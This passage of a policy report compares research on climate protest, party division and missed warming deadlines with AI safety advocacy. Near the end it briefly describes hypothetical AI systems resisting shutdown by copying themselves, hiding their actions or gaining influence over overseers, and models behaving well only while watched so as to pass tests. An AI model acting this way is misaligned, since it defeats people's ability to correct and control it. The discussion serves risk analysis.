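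American results are much less encouraging. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, including the climate strike of September 2019. They compared opinion before and after each wave, and between counties with and without protests. Tweets and web searches about the issue jumped when the protests began but returned to normal within about two weeks. Gethin and Pons could rule out an average shift of more than 1 percentage point in local policy views across the movements. After the climate strike, slightly more Americans held an opinion on climate policy, but views of it did not become more favourable.

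The one clear exception was the wave of protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020, though the killing itself may have changed minds. In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons added data on legislators and found minimal effects on them too, again except after Floyd's death. Protests seldom caused a backlash unless they turned violent.

The German and American results can both be right. German pupils struck on Fridays for a year, whereas the American climate strike was mostly a single wave. German parents who changed their minds could also vote for a Green party with a real chance of winning seats. American voters had to switch to the other main party, and few were likely to do so because environmentalism was already so partisan.

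### Whether disruptive groups help moderate ones

In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people beforehand, then 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after the protests began to wind down. It was looking for a radical flank effect on Friends of the Earth, a moderate group with similar goals.

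Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil between the surveys also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which Social Change Lab takes as evidence that the blockade helped. The relationship is real but weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support:

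*Predicted rise in support = 0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points*

The actual rise was 0.06 points, so greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of it. The UN climate summit in Egypt took place during the same fortnight and may explain some of the rest. It could also explain part of the link, because people who followed the summit closely would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab answers that if general climate news were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with more support for climate policy, and it did not. This is a fair point, but it also means the study found no gain in support for the policies Just Stop Oil wanted. The blockade may have made sympathisers slightly more favourable to climate policy and people who disliked climate groups slightly less favourable, but the evidence for this was too weak to be sure.

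Experiments can separate the effect of a protest from that of other news, because researchers randomly assign people to read about different protests. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which 8,001 French adults read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a comparison group. The more extreme the protest, the less they supported the activists and climate policies, and the less willing they were to join the movement. Reading about extreme protest did not make them more supportive of a moderate group. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, Schürmann's study in Germany, found that blockades and attacks on art reduced sympathy for the movement, mainly among left-leaning people, but did not change support for its policies. Joly and co-authors likewise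 found that people disliked obstructive protest without turning against its goals.

| Study | Method | Support for climate groups | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab | British survey before and after a blockade | Moderate group gained slightly | No clear link |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | French experiment | Activists lost, moderates gained nothing | Fell |
| Schürmann | German surveys and experiments | Fell | No change |
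| Joly | Survey experiment | Negative view of the tactics | No significant change |

The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* advises caution about such experiments because participants usually read one short account of a protest, while the public hears about real ones repeatedly and from several sources. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the criticism is reasonable.

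Studies of real protests have a different weakness, because the effects of news can look like effects of the protests. Streyczek (2025) found this by chance in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, which compared Germans surveyed in the two weeks before and after road blockades and paint attacks by the group Last Generation. The protests had no significant effect on support for the Greens, but only 29 of them suited the method, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 7. Support for the Greens and worry about the climate rose briefly on the day before the protests, probably because news about the environment was moving both opinion and activists. With only one survey before the protests and one after, a researcher could easily have attributed that rise to the protesters.

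Whether a radical flank helps a movement seems to depend on what the public thinks the radicals have done. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radicals can help or harm the wider movement and thought harm more likely when they use violence. The Hamburg researchers suspect that blocking cars offends Germans much as violence does. German newspapers covered Last Generation mainly as a story about crime and extremism, while they usually reported the school strikers' demands. A survey reported by Clean Energy Wire found that 85 per cent of Germans rejected the blockades and 8 per cent sympathised with them, yet most favoured the move to clean energy.

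Together, these studies suggest that disruption makes protesters less popular but seldom changes what people think of the policies they demand. Disruption helps protesters mainly by drawing attention. After the motorway protests, 92 per cent of Britons said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, although the blockade needed only one or two people on each gantry.

### From attention to laws and emissions

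Protest seems to get an issue onto politicians' agendas. The Climate Emergency Fund's review cites research showing that the US Congress held more hearings on the environment when there were more environmental protests, and that German legislators spoke more about climate after school strikes in their districts. It also cites studies in which protest had little influence once legislators moved from discussing a problem to voting on a law.

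Britain's net zero target shows how easily protest can get too much credit for a policy. Extinction Rebellion blocked central London in April 2019, and the share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17 to 29 per cent. Parliament adopted the target in June, but ministers had asked for advice on it about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The protests may have made the vote easier, but they did not start the process. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025, and Parliament chose 2050.

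Social Change Lab estimated that Extinction Rebellion had prevented between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each pound it spent. That range gives a donor little guidance, because many other ways of cutting emissions would be cheaper if the low figure is right, and almost none would be if the high figure is right.

The best-known direct evidence on emissions is a 2018 comparison of US states from 1990 to 2007 by Muñoz and colleagues. They found that emissions fell in states where environmental protest increased, even after adjusting for population, income, political attitudes, fuel taxes and dependence on the fossil fuel industry. The number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference.

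Campaigners often cite this result, but it does not show that protest caused the cuts. A state that is losing heavy industry and attracting graduates may get both more protesters and lower emissions as a result, and the study had nothing like the German rain to separate the effect of protest from the effect of those changes. Muñoz and colleagues also controlled for the state's environmental policies. If protest works mainly by getting governments to pass laws, that control should have removed much of the link between protest and emissions. The link that remains must come from something else, such as companies responding directly to protest, policies missing from the count, or unmeasured differences between states.

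*Climate strikes and corporate emissions* (Santi and Torsin, 2026) tested whether companies respond directly to protests. American companies with headquarters within 5 kilometres of a strike in September 2019 later cut their own emissions by about 12 per cent compared with companies further away. The total reduction was about 5.3 million tonnes, slightly more than the world emits in an hour. Both groups had followed similar trends before the strikes, which rules out some other explanations, but the pandemic began six months later and may have affected companies in city centres differently.

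Protest can also work slowly. Parts of the United States with lower turnout for the first Earth Day in 1970 had dirtier air twenty years later than places with higher turnout, Grist reports. Gethin and Pons cite research that traces the lasting change in attitudes to people who were at school at the time, so campaigners may have to wait for pupils to grow up before protest changes a country.

Protesters are more likely to win when they have one target. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a survey of several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects, in which 28 per cent of the coal projects were cancelled or delayed. Investors also abandon many projects that nobody opposes, so protesters cannot take credit for every cancellation or delay.

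### How American environmentalism became partisan

Republicans and Democrats once both supported environmental protection. President Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and in 1990 large majorities of both parties passed a law to reduce acid rain under President George H. W. Bush. Climate is now among the most divisive issues in American politics, and protest alone is unlikely to reduce this division. *Does Climate Protest Work?*, an American experiment, found that civil disobedience made Democrats more favourable to the movement and had no effect on Republicans.

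Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, blames part of the division on environmentalists' choices. He wrote a history of the division and drew lessons from it for other movements in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. In his account, the most important mistake was relying on one party. Al Gore was devoted to the cause and was rising from the House to the Senate and then the vice-presidency, so campaigners worked through him and other Democrats. They did not build similar relationships with rising Republicans, though Heninger thinks some would have been interested.

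Heninger thinks badly designed proposals then gave opponents something to unite against. President Clinton's 1993 energy tax was based on the heat content of fuel, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), instead of on greenhouse gas emissions, and it exempted favoured industries. Republicans under Newt Gingrich campaigned against it and won the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years. Opponents could also unite against the Kyoto Protocol, because the Senate had already rejected its terms.

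Environmental groups also took up their allies' positions on unrelated issues and regularly endorsed Democrats, which gave people who agreed with them only about the environment less reason to join. Finally, in the late 1980s the movement turned from local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and dams in the Grand Canyon, to climate change, a global one. Local disputes often produce cross-party alliances, because national leaders have not told their supporters which side to take.

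Heninger concludes that partisanship was avoidable. He accepts that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame, and that one movement's history is a risky basis for general advice. His best evidence is that in 1995, two years after the tax fight, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science, so campaigners still had time to find allies at the others.

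The energy tax is weaker evidence than he suggests. Clinton put it in a budget bill that no House Republican voted for, so a better-designed tax in the same bill would probably have divided the parties just as sharply. Exempting industries is not always a mistake either, because a similar exemption helped protect Germany's solar law.

Campaigners later tried what Heninger recommends, with poor results. John McCain, a Republican senator, co-sponsored the emission caps that the Senate rejected in 2003 and 2005. In 2008 a group founded by Gore paid for an advertisement in which Gingrich and the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi agreed that the country should act on climate. Gingrich later called appearing in it the dumbest thing he had done in years. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. By then Republican voters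 and donors were punishing such cooperation. These failures suggest that the division was hard to reverse, but they do not show that it was inevitable in 1990.

A stronger objection is that American parties also moved apart on guns, abortion and immigration, where campaigners made different choices. A broader trend was dividing voters and politicians into two camps, and environmentalists could at most have slowed the split over their own issue. They also could not have kept to local problems without giving up on climate change.

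Britain comes closest to testing the alternative of working with all sides. Campaigners there worked with every main party on the 2008 climate law, and the agreement behind it lasted until the 2020s. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the law. Britain differs from the United States in many ways, including a much smaller fossil fuel industry, but its record supports a modest version of Heninger's claim. Working with both sides can keep an issue out of party politics for many years, long enough for a country to build a lot of wind farms, but not permanently.

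### Whether disasters do a movement's work

Protest and alliances may work slowly, but the evidence on opinion suggests that disasters don't persuade people any faster. In the German survey, concern rose by 1.2 percentage points after protests but by only 0.5 to 0.8 points after major heatwaves or dry spells, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. The Yale review also includes evidence that protests got more media coverage than extreme weather at home.

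*Notes from the other existential risk* uses Hurricane Sandy and the Pakistan floods as examples. The two disasters had rather different results, which Krznaric's three conditions (a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas) help to explain. Sandy flooded New York eight days before the 2012 presidential election. Congress soon approved about $60 billion, mainly for repairs and flood protection, but passed no limit on emissions. The idea of a limit was ready, since the House had passed one in 2009, but campaigners had no way to make the Republicans who now controlled the House vote for it.

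The 2022 floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people and helped change policy. Poor countries had asked for decades for a fund to pay for climate damage, and rich countries had refused. Pakistan happened to lead the main negotiating group of developing countries that year, and in November the UN summit agreed to create the fund. The crisis came when an organised group already had a proposal ready, although the group was made up of diplomats, not protesters. But by 2025 countries had pledged less than $1 billion to the fund, while the floods had cost Pakistan about $30 billion. The fund also does nothing to reduce emissions.

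Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors is the closest match to Krznaric's conditions, though many climate campaigners regret it. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed a plan in 2002 to close the reactors. When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government had just extended the reactors' lives. Within four months it reversed course, and parliament voted to close them all by 2022.

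The three conditions do not guarantee change. Australia had all three: huge bushfires in the summer of 2019–20, mass school strikes a few months earlier, and a carbon price it had already tried and repealed. Its government left its climate policy largely unchanged and did not lose office until more than two years later. The theory is also hard to disprove, because after any failure someone can say that the movement was not disruptive enough or the ideas were not ready. It is more useful as advice on what to prepare than as a forecast.

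*Notes from the other existential risk* describes a similar course of events in AI. In 2026 many people saw a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning about autonomous systems. Most of the coverage consisted of shock or debate over whether this crisis was big enough to bring regulation. Others then pointed out that the hack had happened in a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and journalists turned to other stories. The missing safeguards matter for judging the danger, but campaigners had no organised supporters who could have kept politicians interested while experts worked out what the hack meant.

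### AI protests, polls and data-centre votes

AI protests are still very small. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, as Transformer reported. PauseAI's largest march, in London, had about 300. In the first global school strike, in March 2019, an estimated 300,000 people demonstrated in Germany alone. Social Change Lab's review mostly covered movements with at least 1,000 active participants, so the research on mass protest provides little evidence about AI safety so far.

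A small group can get attention by being disruptive, as Just Stop Oil did, but AI safety is badly placed to benefit. Half of Britons already supported Friends of the Earth, so they had a familiar moderate group to compare with the radicals. Few people could name a moderate AI safety organisation. Social Change Lab itself thinks radical groups may help moderate ones most in large movements where the public can easily tell them apart, which is close to Leicht's argument. Some moderate AI safety groups are trying to distinguish themselves from radicals. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Recordings had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

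AI also has features that make protest less likely to succeed. The Climate Emergency Fund's review cites a survey of research on 54 movements, nearly all of which had some influence on policy. Movements found it hardest to change policy where a lot of money or political power was at stake, or where the issue was military, and all three conditions apply to advanced AI.

Public opinion is much more favourable to AI safety than the size of the crowds suggests. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the agency that carries out deportations. In another survey, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but the marchers in San Francisco were mostly men, so the organisers had yet to reach many of the people who were most worried.

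Republicans and Democrats have not yet divided over AI as they have over climate. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. Prominent critics of the industry include Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right. Heninger, writing in 2024, compared AI safety to climate campaigning in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds and either party might have taken up the cause. Much of his advice therefore still applies, but it may not for long, because campaign committees on both sides of the AI debate now spend heavily on elections.

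The clearest show of public anger so far came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes crossed party lines, as Heninger would expect of a local issue. The measures can also restrict construction, which no AI march has done.

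But opponents of data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Environmentalists also started with local complaints, and they lost much of their Republican support after they moved on to a global danger. AI safety advocates who want to recruit these voters would be asking them to make the same shift from local complaints to a global danger. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, or offer to pay for its own power station and recycle its water. Many of the voters would then have what they wanted, and the company could train the same models.

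## What it means to miss a climate deadline

On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a report on what governments can do now that warming is certain to pass 1.5°C. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reported that, to stay within the carbon budget, the world would have had to cut emissions steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031. Campaigners had organised around the 1.5°C limit since 2018, so by their own measure they had failed. How much they lost depends on what kind of deadline it was.

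### Thresholds, limits and dates

The word "deadline" can refer to a physical threshold, an agreed limit or a campaign date. A physical threshold is a point past which a change in nature keeps going by itself. For example, if the ocean warms the edge of an ice sheet enough, the ice may keep retreating even after the warming stops. An agreed limit, such as 1.5°C, is the most warming that governments say they will accept, and they can change it. A campaign date, such as "12 years left", is the year when the world would reach a limit at an assumed rate of warming.

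Only a physical threshold can make a climate deadline hard. The climate has many such thresholds at different temperatures, and crossing one does not mean crossing them all, so the deadline for the climate as a whole is soft.

### How 1.5°C became a countdown

Negotiators worked towards a 2°C limit on warming for nearly two decades. By 1990, scientists had suggested that the risk of extensive damage would rise quickly beyond 2°C, according to The Conversation's *1.5°C*. European environment ministers, including Angela Merkel, adopted the limit as a goal in 1996.

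Small island states pressed for a limit of 1.5°C because they thought 2°C of warming would flood their land. At Copenhagen in 2009 they won only a promise to consider it later, and in Paris in 2015 governments agreed to "pursue efforts" towards it. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) concludes that the number came from these negotiations, and that the IPCC endorsed it only afterwards, in a special report that governments had requested. The limit still had a scientific justification. The special report found that 1.5°C of warming would destroy 70 to 90 per cent of the world's warm-water coral reefs, and 2°C nearly all of them.

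The special report, published in October 2018, also estimated when warming would reach the limit. The simplest version of the calculation is:

*Years left = (limit − warming so far) ÷ warming per year*

Warming had reached about 1.0°C by 2017 and was rising by about 0.02°C a year, a rate that would take it to 1.5°C in 25 years. Allowing for uncertainty, the IPCC gave a range of 2030 to 2052, or 12 to 34 years from 2018. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan "12 years" to the short end of this range. Another likely source is the IPCC's finding that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 to stay close to 1.5°C. On that reading, 2030 was a milestone on the way to zero emissions.

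The slogan was a better forecast than its critics expected, since human-caused warming is now on course to reach 1.5°C around 2030. But the IPCC never claimed that action after that date would be too late.

### The argument against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, who include the policy researcher Oliver Geden and the geographer Mike Hulme, object to campaign dates in general. Their argument runs:

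1. Scientists and politicians turned "dangerous" climate change into a temperature, then a carbon budget, then a number of years. The resulting date looks like a scientific finding but depends on a political choice.
2. Politicians who face a date they cannot easily meet will be tempted to extend it.
3. Talk of an emergency can be used to justify authoritarian government or risky technology.
4. If the date passes without a visible disaster, people will trust climate science less.
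5. A countdown makes meeting the date the only test of a policy, so fairness gets neglected. It also appeals mainly to people who are already worried, and alienates others.

Therefore climate scientists, and the IPCC in particular, should publicly challenge the claim that only 12 years are left.

Governments can extend a climate deadline in two main ways. They can let temperatures pass the limit for a while and count the carbon budget from the moment temperatures return to it, which allows more emissions in the meantime. Or they can reflect sunlight away from the Earth, a proposal known as solar geoengineering. That would stop warming quickly but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so governments would have to keep doing it until someone removed the gas.

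Defenders of deadlines usually reply that dates focus effort and let people hold governments to account. Asayama and colleagues accept that the countdown may have increased the sense of urgency behind the school strikes. *Notes from the other existential risk* criticises the cliff-edge image but says the numbers gave advocates something to hold governments to. Because the Paris process set a February 2025 deadline for new national plans, Carbon Brief could report that 95 per cent of countries had missed it. Dutch courts could hardly have enforced an order to cut emissions as soon as possible, but in the Urgenda case they set a target for 2020, which the Netherlands narrowly met with help from the pandemic.

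These successes all involve deadlines for a particular government to act. A movement can use such deadlines without also naming a date after which everyone is supposedly doomed. The objections are strongest against dates of that second kind, because nobody can enforce them and the public will notice when life goes on.

The prediction that politicians would extend the deadline has come true. UNEP now measures progress against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Its head, Inger Andersen, says 1.5°C is still the goal but the world must approach it "from above" (Al-Monitor, 2026). This keeps pressure on governments, but also lets them say they have not abandoned a limit they are about to break. The fears about emergency politics have less support so far, since most parliaments that declared a climate emergency gave their governments no new powers.

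### Three years to safeguard the climate

In a June 2017 essay in *Nature*, Christiana Figueres, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and colleagues warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" unless emissions began to fall by 2020. Figueres had led the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and she had just launched a campaign called Mission 2020.

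The essay put the remaining carbon budget at between 150 and 1,050 billion tonnes. The range was wide because it covered both 1.5°C and "well below" 2°C, and because scientists calculated the budgets in different ways. The midpoint, 600 billion tonnes, would last 15 years at the emission rate of the time. Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017), in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020*, calculated that if emissions peaked in 2020, they would have to fall to zero within about twenty years to stay within that 600-billion-tonne budget.

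In this calculation, the task gets steadily harder with delay, with no sudden change at 2020. If the world had emitted 40 billion tonnes a year from the start of 2017, it would have had 480 billion tonnes left to emit at the start of 2020, enough for emissions to fall in a straight line to zero over 24 years. Waiting until 2025 would have left 280 billion tonnes and 14 years. The choice of 2020 rested on a judgement about how fast a cut was still realistic.

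Figueres and colleagues hedged their claim with "almost" and admitted that their goals for 2020 might be "idealistic at best, unrealistic at worst". The World Economic Forum (2017) was less careful in its publicity, comparing the campaign to a James Bond film in which the hero disarms the doomsday device with seconds to spare, and describing 2020 as the last moment to turn back.

In mid-2020, in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked the essay's milestones and found that the world had met none of the specific ones. According to later figures, it reached several soon afterwards.

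| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure in mid-2020 | When the world reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions falling | Falling, because of the pandemic | Not yet in a lasting way |
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 | 2023 |
| Electric cars are 15% of new sales | 2.6% in 2019 | 2023 |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 | About 2021 |
| Cities renovate 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% for all renovation | Not yet |
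| No new coal plants approved after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of coal power added in 2019 | Not yet |

Reynolds predicted that advocates would respond by extending the deadline. Figueres had arguably done so already. *The Future We Choose*, which she published with Tom Rivett-Carnac that February, called for the world to halve emissions by 2030. At the end of the year Andersen called the situation "a minute to midnight", according to HuffPost's *2020 Was Supposed To Be Our Best Last Chance*.

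Reynolds also feared that missed deadlines would make supporters despair and give opponents an argument to use against them. He noted that Al Gore had warned in 2006 of a point of no return within ten years. Opponents do quote such warnings, but the 2020 date is a poor test of how much damage quoting them does, because the pandemic overshadowed it and few people outside climate policy had heard of it.

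The essay's main claim was roughly right if it referred to 1.5°C. Emissions did not begin a lasting fall by 2020, and six years later UNEP said the chance to avoid a substantial overshoot had gone. The milestones the world reached late were still worth reaching, because every electric car and wind farm reduces later warming, but a campaign that treated 2020 as the last moment had no good way to explain that.

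### What happens after 1.5°C

Warming does damage even below 1.5°C. Each further fraction of a degree, and each further year above the limit, raises the risk of irreversible change, according to a UNEP summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. This agrees with the carbon budget, since five years at 43 billion tonnes a year, multiplied by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, gives 0.097°C.

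Some of this damage comes in steps, as warming crosses thresholds. Rahmstorf and Levermann wrote in 2017 that part of Antarctica's ice had probably already become unstable, which would raise sea level by at least 3 metres over the coming centuries. Other scientists are less sure. Greenland's ice, which could raise sea level by 7 metres, may become unstable somewhere below 2°C of warming. Such a threshold can be a hard deadline for people on low-lying coasts, even though the deadline for the world as a whole is soft.

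Temperatures could later fall back to 1.5°C if people removed more carbon dioxide from the air than they emitted. *Overconfidence in overshoot* estimates that lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would take 220 billion tonnes of net removal, so UNEP's path would need roughly 440 to 660 billion. Apart from planting trees, people now remove about 2 million tonnes a year. Even at a thousand times that rate, removing 220 billion tonnes would take about 110 years.

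These are also middle estimates, and the climate may respond more strongly. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) ran an emissions path designed to keep peak warming close to 1.5°C through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model. For each version, it calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove to bring warming to 1.5°C in 2100. The middle half of the results ranged from zero to 400 billion tonnes. The paper recommends building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as insurance, and warns against using that capacity to justify slower emissions cuts.

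Returning to 1.5°C would not undo all the damage from exceeding it. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that every century spent above the limit adds about 40 centimetres to the sea level in 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres without an overshoot. Nor would cooling bring back extinct species or people killed by heatwaves. But it would still help, because a slow decline in temperature after the peak avoids about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise compared with staying at the peak.

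Adaptation has to allow for peak warming, even if temperatures later fall. Someone who builds a sea wall in 2030 cannot count on cooling, because it may never happen. Schleussner and colleagues find that possible cooling would matter only to plans that look at least 50 years ahead. Most national adaptation plans cover 30 years or less.

According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, campaigners long resisted adaptation because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions, and adaptation is still underfunded. The fear was reasonable, since politicians who wanted to avoid emission cuts sometimes recommended adaptation instead. But neglecting adaptation did not produce the cuts, and it left poor countries less prepared for warming that was already unavoidable.

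### How activists respond to failure

Missing a deadline also affects the people who campaigned for it. *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,663 supporters of various causes, including opponents of gas drilling, to imagine taking part in a protest. The researchers told them at random that the protest had succeeded or failed, and that its tactics had been conventional or radical.

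People who read about a failed protest were more likely to feel unhappy about belonging to the movement, but also more likely to say that it should redouble its efforts. They were also more willing to use radical tactics, though Dolan (2022) reports in *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* that this effect was small and varied between causes. When the failed protest was a conventional one, people also came up with more new ideas for persuading officials. However, imagining one failed protest is very different from losing a campaign of many years.

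Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, used these results to simulate a movement over many protests. After each one, an authority signals success or failure. Committed protesters may interpret a failure as a success, for instance because the protest won new members, and may persuade others in their network. Each protester then decides whether to continue:

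*Stay active if alienation from the movement ≤ (willingness to innovate + moral conviction + energy) ÷ 3*

A moderate movement survived when the authority sometimes gave way and protesters could dispute that they had failed. When the authority kept refusing and the failure was undeniable, people stopped protesting but became more willing to use radical methods if they ever protested again.

The simulation suggests a drawback of deadlines that Asayama and colleagues did not discuss. When a date or limit is either met or missed, failure is hard to dispute, whereas the message that "every fraction of a degree matters" gives supporters a reason to continue. Climate groups seem to understand this problem. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics complained that UNEP had said too little about phasing out fossil fuels, and the World Resources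 Institute stressed in its *Statement* (2026) that the world could still return to 1.5°C.

The model's results are weak evidence about real movements because they depend on the rules that Thomas and colleagues built in. British protest did become smaller and more disruptive after 2020, as the model would predict, but the pandemic had also ended the mass marches. Reinterpreting failure also carries a risk, because a movement that can call any result a success may never drop a tactic that does not work.

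### Whether AI's deadline is hard or soft

The case for a hard deadline in AI safety is that people might lose the ability to correct their mistakes. People normally stop a faulty machine and repair it, but a sufficiently capable AI system that did not want to be stopped could copy itself to other computers, hide what it was doing or gain influence over the people in charge. If it succeeded, nobody could repair it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that researchers must therefore get the first dangerously capable system right on the first try. With climate change, people can still respond after crossing a threshold, for example by moving away from a rising sea.

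The case for a soft deadline starts with the harms AI already causes, such as fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These harms grow gradually, so a law that comes late still reduces them. Developers also release models in succession, so they can find faults while the models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. An AI that escaped would need computing power and money, and might face companies, governments and other AI systems trying to contain it.

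If faults in weak AI models resemble those in strong ones, developers can learn from each incident and may never reach a point where everything depends on one attempt. But a model that behaves well only because it expects to be caught misbehaving could pass every test until it was capable enough to avoid detection, and the record of earlier models would then be falsely reassuring.

Harm can also build up gradually and become irreversible. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world where people hand more and more decisions to AI systems pursuing easily measured goals, until they can no longer change course. No single day in that story would look like a deadline. Companies already commonly take a smaller irreversible step when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because they cannot recall the copies.

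AI therefore probably has soft deadlines for most harms. It may have a hard deadline for loss of control, but nobody knows at what level of capability. Advocates who announce a year for that hard deadline risk the loss of trust that Asayama and colleagues feared. They could instead set deadlines for actions, such as the date by which a government must have a tested plan for shutting down a dangerous system.

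Some plans for AI safety also resemble plans that accept a climate overshoot. In 2023 OpenAI announced it would try to build an AI system that could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. Like a plan that depends on large-scale carbon removal, this relies on a future tool to reduce a danger that is growing now. The tool may work, and AI research tools are improving much faster than carbon removal. But developers who count on such a tool need to know what they will do if it arrives late, especially if the damage cannot be reversed.

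### What late success is worth, and the case for adaptation

Late success is still valuable when a deadline is soft. If climate campaigners achieve in 2040 what they wanted by 2030, the delay adds about 0.2°C to peak warming at today's rate of emissions, but they still prevent the warming that further delay would cause. Partial success is valuable too, since half the cut in emissions avoids about half the warming.

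With a hard deadline, success has value only if it comes in time. Suppose there is a constant yearly chance *h* that people lose control of AI for good, until advocates succeed after *n* years:

*Chance of succeeding in time = (1 − h)ⁿ*

If *h*, the annual chance of permanently losing control of AI, is 5 per cent, advocates who need ten years have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in time, and those who need twenty have a 36 per cent chance. If *h* is 20 per cent, those who need ten years have only an 11 per cent chance. The true value of *h* is unknown and would change as AI improves, but an uncertain hard deadline is no reason to give up, because each year of delay lowers the chance of success without reducing it to zero. Climate campaigners who miss their date can still prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming, whereas AI safety advocates would have no further chance to succeed after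 a permanent loss of control.

The climate movement's late victories are therefore encouraging for work on fraud or unemployment, but much less so for work on loss of control. Making solar power cheap took thirty years of effort, which would have been worth little if the outcome had become irreversible after ten.

Adaptation can reduce the harm whichever kind of deadline applies. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting AI systems blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones, and they recommend adaptive measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. Against cyberattacks, for example, operators can keep critical machinery off the internet and use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and hospitals can keep backups so that they can recover.

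Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to loss of control. Repair is no use after a complete loss of control, but avoidance and defence can make one less likely. A government can keep people in charge of decisions that would be hard to reverse, and better-protected computers would leave an escaped system fewer machines to run on. With such measures, people could survive and correct some failures that would otherwise have been permanent.

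As in climate policy, companies may use adaptation as an excuse to avoid limits on what they build. Adaptation also takes time, because hospitals and power stations often run software for decades when replacing it is expensive and risky. Even a government that relies on adaptation therefore has to start before the dangerous systems exist.

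## How much of the climate record fits into AI's time

A method can prevent a permanent loss of control of AI only if its lag, the time from one step to the next, is shorter than the window. The climate record shows how long the movement's methods have taken. Estimates of the window come from forecasts of AI progress, some of which became much shorter in November 2026.

### How long the treaties took

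| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC founded, November 1988 | Framework convention signed, June 1992 | 3½ years |
| IPCC founded | Kyoto Protocol adopted, December 1997 | 9 years |
| Kyoto adopted | Kyoto in force, February 2005 | 7 years (8 by calendar year) |
| IPCC founded | Kyoto's limits first apply, January 2008 | 19 years |
| IPCC founded | Paris Agreement adopted, with targets from nearly every country, December 2015 | 27 years |
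| Antarctic ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |

Diplomats spent little of this time writing treaties. They drafted the 1992 convention in about 15 months and finished the Kyoto Protocol less than three years after their first annual summit, held in Berlin in 1995. Much of the delay before the Paris Agreement came from waiting for enough countries to ratify Kyoto and then looking for a successor that would cover both China and the United States. An AI treaty that left out either country would probably need a successor too, however quickly diplomats wrote it.

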